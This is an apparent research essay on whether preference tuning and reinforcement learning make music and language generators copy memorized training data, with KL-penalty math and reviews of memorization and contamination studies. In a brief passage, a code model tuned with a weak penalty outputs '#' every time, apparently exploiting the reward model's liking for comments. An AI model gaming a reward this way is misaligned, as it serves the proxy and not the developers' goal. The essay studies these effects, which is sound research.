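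Matching the answers on correctness removes one alternative explanation, that probable answers are more often true. But two correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and grammar, and a language model usually assigns a clumsy sentence a low probability. Raters who marked down clumsy writing would produce a positive $\alpha$ even if they had no preference for familiar text. The estimate therefore probably mixes typicality bias with real differences in quality.

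That problem would be worse in music, which has no rating equivalent to correctness. Audio probabilities are also a poor guide to what people find familiar. A generator can easily predict a held chord or a steady beat, but few listeners would choose a minute of either over a song. A researcher who ran the same test on music without controlling for such easily predicted sounds could find a small or even negative $\alpha$ even if listeners liked conventional melodies.

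### Do trained judges pick up the bias?

If preference data strongly favors predictable text, training on it might teach a model to favor such text too. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two families of small open language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They tested each version of the models, from the original through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) to DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

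The models' writing did become more predictable. Per-token surprisal, measured with an outside model, was 7% to 9% lower in stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower in those from the trained versions of Zephyr. Almost all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and DPO did not lower surprisal further.

Training hardly changed how often the models chose the more predictable story when asked which was better. No trained version became even one percentage point more likely to choose it. With only ten story prompts, the study could have missed a small shift, but the authors estimate that any increase was at most about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Training did strengthen some other tendencies, such as a preference for longer stories.

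This is compatible with the finding about human raters, because Zhang and colleagues measured a bias in people's ratings, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training changed the opinions language models gave when prompted. A reward model trained only to predict people's choices could absorb more of their bias than a chatbot does. The OLMo-2 models also leaned slightly toward predictable stories before this training, although Zephyr's starting model did not. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every judge trained on human preferences strongly favors predictable work.

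The study also shows that predictability is hard to separate from quality. The researchers tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in how predictable they were. Asking the model for an improbable story had no effect. Making its word choices more random did produce less predictable stories, but some of them contradicted themselves. In one, a river that had vanished centuries ago also appeared on a map. When the researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge with the same preference might be recognizing better writing rather than favoring predictability.

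### A test with matched songs

To test whether a reward model favors copies, researchers would need pairs of equally good-sounding clips in which one clip copies a training song. If "Tin Lanterns" were the training song, the same singer and band could record its chorus and a new chorus with the same words, chords and tempo. Listeners who did not know the original would confirm that the two recordings were equally well made, and the reward model would score both.

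Even with careful matching, the real chorus might deserve a higher score, since famous songs are often famous because people like them. Verhoeven and colleagues' method suggests a solution, comparing a model that has trained on an item with one that has not. Researchers could divide several hundred little-known songs into two groups and train one copy of a generator on each group until it had memorized the songs. They would then build a reward model from each generator, as Cideron and colleagues did, using the same listener choices for both. Each song would be memorized by one reward model and new to the other. If "Tin Lanterns" consistently scored higher with the model that had memorized it, the song's quality could not be the reason.

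The band could also make a third version of each chorus to separate recognition from typicality. In "Tin Lanterns", for example, it could replace the unusual last note of the hook with the one most listeners would expect. A reward model that gives higher scores to memorized songs should score the original ending higher, while one that gives higher scores to typical music should score the conventional ending higher, even though that ending makes the copy less exact.

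If the reward model rated the memorized chorus higher 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 songs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 800 songs. A song can be famous without a generator having memorized it, so testing the effect of fame would require well-known songs and human listeners, some of whom knew the originals.

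Google could run a simpler check with the data it already has. It could calculate how probable each clip in MusicRL's 300,000 pairs was under MusicLM, then test whether users chose the more probable clip when the automatic quality scores were equal. This would be a musical version of the HelpSteer test. It could reveal a taste for typical music, but the data would probably include too few copies to show much about recognition. Suno may have enough data for that. If one clip in every 1,000 were a copy, ten million recorded choices would include about 20,000 between a copy and something new.

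## How could optimizing a reward make copies more frequent?

Optimizing a reward can turn a slight preference for copies into a large increase in copying if the generator already produces some copies and the KL penalty is weak. If 1 track in 176 were a copy and copies won 60% of comparisons, their share could rise to between 0.85% and 25%, depending on the strength of the penalty. If they won only 40%, the same process could nearly eliminate them. These figures describe an ideal end point that real training may not reach. They also assume that the generator is tuned on its own music. Tuning it on existing recordings can teach it songs it could not produce before.

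### The ideal tuned model

For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model produces the song $x$, $p(x)$ the song's probability after tuning, and $r(x)$ its reward. Tuning tries to maximize

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, the distance used in the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

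*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with standard calculus. At the best possible $p$, moving a little probability from one song to another cannot improve the total. A little extra probability must therefore be worth the same whichever song receives it. Differentiating the objective gives that worth, so for every song

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

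Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other model does as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between any candidate model and this one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical.

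Now suppose that every copy has the same reward and every new song scores $\Delta$ less. Dividing the formula for copies by the formula for new songs removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\text{odds of a copy after tuning} = \text{odds before} \times \exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if copies win a share $w$ of their comparisons with new songs, then $\exp(\Delta) = w/(1-w)$. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of a copy by $(w/(1-w))^{1/\beta}$. If copies win 60% of comparisons, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 at $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, at $\beta = 0.1$.

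### From 1 copy in 176 to 1 in 4

Suppose a generator copies "Tin Lanterns" in 1 of every 176 tracks when a user enters the song's lyrics. That is 0.57% of tracks, or one copy for every 175 new songs. This rate is only an illustration, based on the number of times GEMA entered one of its prompts, because nobody has published Suno's actual rate. $\Delta$ is 0.405 if copies win 60% of comparisons and −0.405 if they win 40%.

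| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Copying rate if copies win 60% | Copying rate if copies win 40% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.85% | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.01% |

The last row is very sensitive to the size of the preference. If copies won 55% of comparisons instead of 60%, the rate at $\beta = 0.1$ would be about 4%. The rate also depends on how often the generator copied before optimization. With the 60% preference, a generator that started out copying in 1 of every 1,000 tracks would end up at 5.5%.

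It is hard to say which row is most realistic, because only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. MusicRL's results allow a rough estimate of $\beta$. If the original generator's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the ideal tuned model raises the average by $s^2/\beta$. Cideron and colleagues reported a rise of about 3 points, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.33 if the standard deviation was 1, and about 0.08 if it was 0.5. The bottom row is therefore plausible.

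A developer who monitors the KL penalty as an average per token could also easily miss a fortyfold increase in copying. In the example, raising the copying rate from 0.57% to 25% moves the tuned model only 0.73 nats from the reference model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Spread over the 6,000 tokens of a thirty-second MusicGen clip, this is roughly 0.0001 nats per token.

Choosing the better of two tracks has a much smaller effect. About 1 pair in 88 contains a copy, and the copy wins 60% of those comparisons, so copies make up about 0.68% of the winners. Even if copies always won, their share would at most double. If the developer trained the generator to match the winners, had it produce new pairs and repeated the process ten times, their share would reach about 3.4%.

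Repeated tuning can also weaken the KL penalty. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the multipliers compound, and five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ raise copying to 25%, the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$. Cideron and colleagues moved the reference this way for the best version of MusicRL. They tuned the generator first on automatic scores and then on the users' reward, and in the second stage they measured the KL penalty from the already tuned model instead of the original MusicLM.

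### Copies also compete with the best new songs

The example unrealistically assumes that all new songs score the same. Some would score well above average, and optimization with a weak penalty would make those songs much more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one song scores one point higher than another, its probability is multiplied by a factor 22,000 times as large.

If the new songs' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and copies of "Tin Lanterns" all score $\Delta$ above the average, tuning multiplies the odds of a copy by

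$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

With $\Delta = 0.405$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.28 in the new songs' rewards cancels the copies' advantage. This spread is small, because a new song one standard deviation above average would beat an average one only 57% of the time. If the new songs varied more than that, copies would become rarer, even though listeners preferred copies to the average new song.

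This would not protect against copying in every case. If the generator has memorized many songs, their scores could vary as much as the new songs' scores, which would cancel out the effect. "Tin Lanterns" could also be far better than anything new the generator can make from the same prompt. That is plausible for a hit, and it would make the copy's advantage much larger than 0.405.

### A preference for typical music

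Copies might gain in another way if listeners favor typical music, as raters seem to do with text. Zhang and colleagues represent this preference by adding $\alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ to the reward. Putting that into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the part of the reward that reflects real quality. Among equally good songs, tuning raises each probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes probable songs even more probable.

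Suppose again that the copy has a probability of 1/176, and a million new songs of the same quality split the rest evenly. The copy is then about 5,700 times as probable as any single new song. If $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, the power is 1.5 and the copy's share rises to about 30%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the share is about 97%.

A conventional song gains much less than a memorized one. Slow ballads on four stock chords may make up most of the generator's output, but that probability is divided among a vast number of different ballads, each very unlikely. If a group of $n$ equally probable songs has a total share $P$, then at power 2 the group's weight is $P^2/n$. A memorized recording with the same share is a single output, so its weight is $P^2$.

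Suppose each conventional song is ten times as probable as each unusual one. At power 2, tuning multiplies a conventional song's odds against an unusual one by 10, and the memorized song's odds against an average new song by 5,700.

The copy's share depends on the number of alternatives. With only 10,000 new songs, it would be about 4% at power 1.5 and 25% at power 2. Real generators can produce far more than a million songs, which would make the shares larger than in the example.

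### Why typicality may matter much less

The example treats the copy as a single exact output, but a generator could perform the same melody in many ways, and Suno's versions of the GEMA songs were new performances. If the copy's probability were divided among 1,000 versions while the million new songs stayed as they were, their combined share would be only 1.3% at power 1.5 and 3.2% at power 2. If each new song also came in 1,000 versions, the copy's share would be the same as in the original example. A copy gains a lot only if its probability is much more concentrated than that of a typical new song.

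Listeners also cannot hear whether the generator has stored a song, so a new ballad may sound just as typical to them as "Tin Lanterns". In that case, the formula would greatly overstate the copy's appeal because it uses the generator's probabilities as a proxy for typicality.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the example uses the log-probability of the whole song. For a clip of 6,000 tokens, switching to the average divides the extra power by 6,000. If $\alpha = 0.57$, their lower estimate, and $\beta = 0.1$, the power would then be 1.001, and the copying rate would stay at about 0.57%.

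But a million new songs is also an unrealistically small number. In a real clip, each token involves some choice, so any exact sequence of 6,000 tokens is extremely unlikely unless the generator has memorized it. If surprise averaged 1 nat per token in a new clip and almost zero in the copy, the copy would gain 0.57 points of reward even with the per-token average. At $\beta = 0.1$, its share would then reach about 63%. Depending on the assumptions, a preference for typical music could have almost no effect on copying or could make copies the most common output.

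These calculations fit token-based generators better than diffusion models, whose developers can only approximate an output's probability. The approximations could make it hard to distinguish a memorized recording from a slightly altered version of it.

### How real training departs from the ideal

Developers usually stop before training reaches its ideal end point. Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM on the users' reward for 5,000 steps but kept the version from step 2,000, which they chose by checking the scores and listening to the music. Stopping early is a bit like using a stronger penalty, but it does not restrain every output equally.

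*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a simple model that maximizes average reward. At each moment, the upward push on an outcome equals its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two outcomes have the same advantage, the more probable one pulls ahead, and its lead keeps growing. A memorized song is far more probable than any single new song, so it could gain an early lead.

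In a real music generator, however, rewarding one ballad for its clear vocals also changes how the generator produces other ballads, because it uses the same parameters for them. Many new songs may improve together, so the copying rate could stay the same for a while even as the reward rises.

Training can also favor one output by chance. According to the ideal formula, a copy that scores the same as the new songs should keep its original share. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a similar situation with three equally correct answers and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each output with others from the same batch. Even when the three answers started out equally likely, the model settled on a single one in all five runs, choosing one answer three times and the other two once each. When the answers started out unequal, the model settled faster and more predictably.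 A memorized song could therefore become more common even if listeners liked it no better than the alternatives, although this test had only three answers and a generator can produce millions of songs.

A very weak penalty makes such a collapse more likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of many good outputs, and that its best option when $\beta$ is small may be to repeat one of them. This prediction is qualitative, with no measured rate. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that even the ideal model often concentrates on a few outputs when the penalty is weak. Either kind of collapse would make a generator's songs more alike, but it would increase copying only if the remaining songs were copies.

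### What listener choices cannot add

The ideal formula multiplies the probabilities that the reference model already assigns, so a song with a probability of zero stays at zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes this point for a choice between two outputs. Real generators rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a song that would come up once in a trillion tracks will almost certainly never be generated during training, and so never be rewarded.

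Reinforcement learning can sometimes build a new ability through small steps that each earn a higher reward. But a reward model that gives high scores to warm vocals and strong choruses does not guide the generator step by step toward a particular song it has never stored.

Listeners' choices also contain very little information. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so MusicRL's 300,000 choices carry at most 37.5 kilobytes. A three-minute MP3 at 128 kilobits per second is about 2.9 megabytes, 77 times as much. The choices probably carry much less than 37.5 kilobytes, because listeners disagree. If each listener picks the more popular clip 72% of the time, as MusicRL's data roughly suggest, each choice carries only about 0.14 bits about which clip is more popular, or about 5 kilobytes for all 300,000.

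The comparison with an MP3 somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a generator works with more heavily compressed sound. In MusicGen's tokens, a three-minute recording takes about 50 kilobytes, which is still more than listeners' choices could carry. A melody takes far less. The seven-note hook in "Tin Lanterns" needs only about 46 bits if each note has one of 12 pitches and one of 8 lengths. So the limit rules out adding a collection of recordings through listeners' choices, but not adding a tune. That is unlikely, though, because listeners only choose between clips the generator has already made. They cannot add a missing melody unless its parts happen to appear in those clips.

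Bringing out a song the generator has already memorized takes much less information. Picking out one track in 176 takes only about 7.5 bits.

The limit applies only to the information that listeners' choices add. A reward model may contain other information, because developers often build it from a network trained on large collections of music. In principle, it could reward features of recordings that the generator had never encountered. But because it gives each clip only a single score, the generator would learn a particular song from it slowly.

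In an experiment with code, a language model memorized few of the programs used to train its reward model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, trained a reward model on short Python programs and used it to tune a small language model that had not trained on them. They gave the tuned model the beginning of each program and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the original. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a match only if a model that had never trained on the programs failed the same test. The tuned model had memorized 0.9% of the programs, compared with 17.6% for a model trained directly on them.

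When Pappu and colleagues made the KL penalty very weak, the tuned model produced the symbol "#" every time instead of reciting the programs. This symbol begins a comment in Python, and comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs. They think the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. A music generator might similarly repeat a pleasant piano chord instead of reproducing a particular song.

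### When the preferred example is a recording

Preference tuning can add new songs to those a generator can copy if developers use existing recordings as the preferred examples. In DPO, a developer could mark "Tin Lanterns" as better than a clip from the generator. Each training step would make the recording's exact tokens more probable, as ordinary training does. The limit on how much information listeners' choices carry doesn't apply here, because the recording itself is training data. A 20-second clip in MusicGen's tokens contains about 5.5 kilobytes, roughly as much information as all of MusicRL's noisy choices.

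Some versions of DPO include ordinary training as a separate step. If developers don't have the model that produced the preference pairs, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the preferred examples. If those examples are recordings, the reference model may memorize some of them before DPO begins.

DPO does limit how much it trains on each pair, since it gives the most weight to pairs the model still orders wrongly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls to about a tenth of its initial value once the recording's log-probability has risen by 30 nats relative to the rejected clip's. Fully memorizing an unfamiliar thirty-second recording with an average surprise of 1 nat per token would require a gain of about 6,000 nats. For a recording the generator can already almost reproduce, 30 nats could be enough. DPO on recordings is therefore most likely to complete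 the memorization of recordings that the generator has already partly memorized, although training on the same recording in many pairs could increase memorization further.

Pappu and colleagues also tested IPO, a relative of DPO that trains directly on preferred and rejected examples. Two language models tuned this way memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the Python examples, about the same as the model trained directly on them and about 20 times the rate of the model tuned with a reward model. The IPO models came from a different family, so the comparison is imperfect. In a test with invented file paths, the directly trained model reproduced the paths in 50% of cases, the IPO models did so in only 0.6%, and the model tuned with a reward model never did. Tuning on preferred examples can therefore cause as much memorization as ordinary training, but it does not always do so.

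Training on recordings could also make a generator's output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four language models on people's survey answers. Before this training, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough examples, all four came close to the human level. A music generator trained on a wide range of recordings might likewise produce more varied songs while copying more of those recordings, and a developer who measured only variety would miss the increase in copying.

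## What happened to copying when other generative models were tuned on preferences or rewards?

The closest measurements come mostly from language models, where tuned models usually recite less of their training text than the original models did. However, much of that drop can come from the supervised stage before preference tuning, and the text often remains stored in the model. Tuning can also make models recall more of what they memorized. Some models that had memorized math problems answered them correctly more often after training on rewards assigned at random.

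### Phrases from the web

The best-known evidence that tuning makes models less original comes from the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). The index measures how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. A search program finds every phrase in the text that meets a given minimum length and also occurs in a collection of 900 million web documents, then calculates the share of the text's words that lie outside those phrases.

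For example, the first seven words of "She closed the door behind her and counted tin lanterns" might appear together somewhere on the web, while none of the last three is part of any matching phrase of five or more words. With a minimum length of five, three of the ten words are unique, or 30%. With a minimum of eight, the seven-word match is too short to count, so the whole sentence is unique. The index adds up these shares over a range of minimum lengths, so a text with long borrowed stretches gets a low score.

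Lu and colleagues had the original and tuned versions of GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo continue novels from an opening sentence. After tuning, the index was 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches counted, but 8.9% lower when close paraphrases counted too. Tuning apparently changed the models' wording more than their content, and the team suggests that the models learned a style people prefer.

A model can have a lower index without reciting particular works. Thousands of novels may contain "closed the door behind her", much as thousands of songs share the four chords of "Tin Lanterns". A recited chapter would match a single document. With paraphrases included, it took an average of 13.4 web documents to account for half the words in a machine-written text, and 41.2 for a human-written one, so the machine-written texts were closer to a few existing documents but not copied from one. Lu and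 colleagues warn that overlap may not be evidence of memorizing a specific document.

The comparison also covers all the changes made between the original model and the finished assistant. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before tuning it on preferences, and the 30.1% figure does not separate the effects of the two stages.

### Later studies of originality

Newer studies have found tuned models to be more original. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMo-7B with a version that had gone through supervised tuning and DPO. The share of five-word phrases in the output that never occurred in OLMo's training data was higher after tuning. It rose from 37% to 42% for story endings, from 41% to 71% for lines of poetry, and from 52% to 56% for solutions to practical problems.

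They suggest that their result differs from the Creativity Index result because Lu and colleagues used a general web collection instead of each model's training data. Their own finding comes from one pair of models.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used embeddings to search the full training data of SmolLM, a family of small language models, for the passages closest in meaning to the models' output. They then divided each similarity score by the typical score for human writing from outside the training data. The tuned models' answers were generally less similar to the training data than the original models' answers.

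Nonsense would also look novel on this measure, so in task-specific tests the team kept only answers that passed a check for correctness or quality. One example suggests the check was too lenient. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the original model answered that it is not harmful (score 4.88), and the tuned model answered that it can cause a blockage (score 0.51). Both answers were kept, although the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. Some of the added novelty may therefore come from mistakes. The study also does not separate the effects of supervised and preference tuning.

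Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, applied the Creativity Index itself to Tulu 3, a newer assistant built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3 scored higher than the original model for stories (0.488 compared with 0.378) and poems (0.654 compared with 0.472), and about the same for speeches. Chen and colleagues used a fixed text collection, the Pile, just as Lu and colleagues had used a fixed web collection, so Padmakumar and colleagues' explanation is probably incomplete. The models and their tuning also differed between the studies.

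Another possibility is that newer assistants have stock phrases that older text collections do not contain. Lu and colleagues expected something like this when they tested GPT-4, so they compared its writing with text from three other language models. Human writers scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 by that measure. A model's writing can therefore move away from existing human writing while staying close to other models' output.

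### Reciting books and web pages

Chen and colleagues also tested copying more directly in the original Llama model, Tulu 3 after supervised tuning, and the finished Tulu 3, which had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. They gave each model the beginning of a real passage and compared its continuation with the original. A continuation counted as recited if it contained, in order, more than half of the next 32 tokens of a web page or of the next 50 tokens of a book.

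| Measure | Original model | After supervised tuning | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web passages recited | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Book passages recited | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 11-word phrases in new stories that also occur in the Pile | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |

Nearly all of the drop in recited book passages happened before any preference tuning. A plausible reason is that supervised tuning changes the model's task from continuing any text it receives to answering a user. The original model continues the opening of a chapter with the rest of the chapter, which is seldom a good answer for an assistant to give.

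The later stages reduced recitation a little more. Supervised tuning had slightly increased the long phrases that new stories shared with the Pile, but the later stages more than halved them. For this model, at least, preference tuning and reinforcement learning did not make copying more common. The table does not separate the effects of those two methods.

### Memorized code before and after tuning

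Pappu and colleagues found that a code model rarely memorized the programs used to train its reward model, but that IPO could lead to far more memorization. They also tested what happens to programs that a model has already memorized.

One study first fine-tuned a small model on Python programs, and the model memorized 319 of about 3,500. The study then tuned it with a reward model that had not been trained on those programs. Afterward, the model could still reproduce 43% to 47% of the 319, whether the KL penalty was strong or weak. According to the paper's abstract, the majority stayed memorized, but these figures are slightly under half. The test counted a program as memorized only if the model's continuation differed from the original by no more than about 10%, so many of the others may have changed only a little.

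This test could detect only losses of memorization, because it tracked only programs the model had memorized before tuning. It also checked only the model's most probable continuation, so a copy could become much more or less common in randomly drawn outputs without changing the count.

A second test, on invented file paths, could have shown an increase in copying. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced the memorized paths in 54.8% of its completions. The rate stayed at 54.8% with the strongest KL penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest. A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence, as the reweighting formula predicts, and this reward evidently favored completions other than the memorized ones.

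The model also memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning after 70 passes through them, and the rate stayed below 1% in a larger model. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, later found that the rate isn't always negligible. A math model reproduced some of its reinforcement-learning questions word for word, and many of the questions had become more probable during training, some by a factor of a million.

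Barbero and colleagues could not explain the increase, because reinforcement learning rewards the answers a model generates, not the questions it receives. Their model was built on Qwen 2.5, which had already memorized many public math problems, so the training may have made it more likely to reproduce them. In a music generator, the equivalent of the questions would be captions or lyrics, not recordings.

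### When random rewards improve test scores

The clearest evidence that tuning can bring out memorized material comes from mathematics. Developers often train language models on math problems by rewarding only correct final answers. In 2025, researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math model improved on standard tests even when they assigned rewards at random. Llama models improved little or not at all.

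Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the tests during its original training. They gave it the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly.

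The team then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, so they seemed to help only when the model already had the answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to a limit in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method they used. GRPO restricts how far a token's probability can move in one update, typically to 20% up or down. When rewards are random, the limit on average pulls down tokens that have risen by more than 20% and pushes up tokens that have fallen by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can cross the limit in either direction, at 60% or 40%. But a token at 85% cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 102%, so the limit can only push it up. Memorized answers consist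 largely of high-probability tokens, so they become even more probable although the reward does not favor them.

Some of the improvement did not come from memorization. The original Qwen model performed much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat formatting than with it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to this format, which only brought it up to the level it could already reach without the formatting.

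Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internal activity of a Qwen model trained on such rewards. During training, the model got better at predicting the memorized answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. They copied the activity of individual layers from the tuned model into the original and identified a few middle layers that seemed to trigger recall of the answers. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers raised or lowered the model's score on the leaked problems. They found no similar pattern in Llama or OLMo.

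Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which it had not memorized. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues conclude that on this test, training improved the format of the answers and brought out skills the model already had.

### Memory or skill?

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that existing skills explain more of the improvement than the leaked tests suggest. They took two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on exactly the same answers to computer-generated math problems, with the same random rewards. The later version, which had begun a stage with more task-focused data, rose from 13.5% accuracy to as much as 80%. The earlier version rose from 2.5% to at most 9.5%.

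Those are the best of 16 runs. The average gain was only 4.5 percentage points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one, so random rewards did not reliably improve a model. Still, because the problems were synthetic, memorized test answers could not easily explain an improvement of this size.

In another experiment, the team replaced the math questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it apparently led the model to practice something useful. Mao and colleagues saw the same contrast in Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1, which had hardly responded to random rewards in the earlier studies. They also note that other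 researchers dispute the explanation based on GRPO's limit.

Both accounts could be correct. Random rewards may strengthen whatever the prompt already tends to bring out, whether that is a memorized answer or a general skill. Since Qwen had both, we cannot tell from its improvement on MATH-500 how much each contributed.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the original training of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens of text. For one copy of each model, they deliberately added the questions and answers from a math test and a coding test, repeated five times within the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the leaked material gave these copies almost no advantage over the clean ones.

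Further tuning restored the advantage of the models that had seen the test items, although the tuning data contained none of those items. After either supervised tuning or reinforcement learning, these models usually scored more than two percentage points higher than the clean models. The advantage was larger after supervised tuning in most cases. The two copies of each model differed only in the planted test items, so those items must have caused any advantage larger than chance. However, the error estimates leave out random variation between training runs, which matters for gaps of a few points.

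Supervised tuning increased the advantage only on the leaked tests, as one would expect if it brought out specific answers. Reinforcement learning increased it on the leaked tests and, to a lesser extent, on related tests that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as evidence that reinforcement learning had turned part of the leaked material into a more general skill.

The math result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the related test consists of edited versions of the leaked questions. A model that remembered the originals might do better on the edited versions without improving in general skill. The coding test does not have this problem. In both subjects the study measured correct answers, so it does not establish how often the models recited a solution.

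### Teaching a model not to recite

Preference tuning can also reduce copying if the preferred example is original and the rejected one is memorized. For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that a model could complete almost word for word. They had another language model paraphrase 16,000 of these passages, then used DPO to make each paraphrase more probable than the memorized passage.

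Preference tuning reduced the original Llama model's recitation of book passages from 15.6% to 1.6% and of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. None of the test passages were in the training pairs, so the effect extended beyond the training examples. When the pairs used randomly chosen passages instead of ones the model had memorized, recitation of books fell only to 12.6%.

The training also sharply reduced recitation that users might want. The model's success rate when asked for the opening of a well-known book or for a poem in the public domain fell from 26.5% to 1.5%.

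To avoid this, Chen and colleagues trained a version of Tulu 3 on examples that each began with an instruction allowing or forbidding copying, and they chose the preferred text to match. With copying allowed, the model supplied the requested quotations 27.5% of the time, almost as often as before the training. With copying forbidden, it did so 10.5% of the time, and its recitation of web passages fell from 16.1% to 7.6%. The same parameters produced both results, so the text was still stored in the model.

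Ordinary tuning can hide memorized text in a similar way. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the original Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce large parts of many books, while its tuned version reproduced almost nothing. They also found that further fine-tuning on other books restored most of the recall.

### What carries over to music

The finding most likely to apply to music generators is that memorized text persists after tuning. Ordinary training stores songs in a music generator's parameters much as it stores books in a language model's, and preference tuning has no term that erases them. A generator that stops producing "Tin Lanterns" when asked for a slow ballad may still produce it when given the lyrics. A developer who tests the tuned generator only with ordinary descriptions could wrongly conclude that the song is no longer memorized.

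The large drop in recitation that language models show after supervised tuning may not carry over to music generators. Tuning shifts a language model from continuing documents to answering questions, but a music generator makes songs both before and after tuning. Its output still resembles its training data, and a memorized hit still satisfies a request for a song.

The random-reward results apply only partly to music. A math problem usually has one correct answer, so a model can get it right by remembering that answer. Many different songs could satisfy a request for a slow ballad, so a copy has no automatic advantage. The closest musical equivalent to the math problem is when a user enters the lyrics of an existing song and hopes to hear that song.

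If Wu and colleagues are right about GRPO's limit, a limit of 20% means that random rewards can never make a token less likely if its probability is already above about 83%. In a token-based music generator, such tokens would be common in memorized passages, but also in silence, held chords and steady beats. Tuning with a noisy reward could therefore make copies more frequent even if listeners didn't prefer them, or it could just make the music more monotonous.

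Raters may also fail to notice copying. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that someone judging a poem might give a high score to a line without knowing that the model had copied it. The same could happen with music, especially if the model copies songs that are well made but little known.

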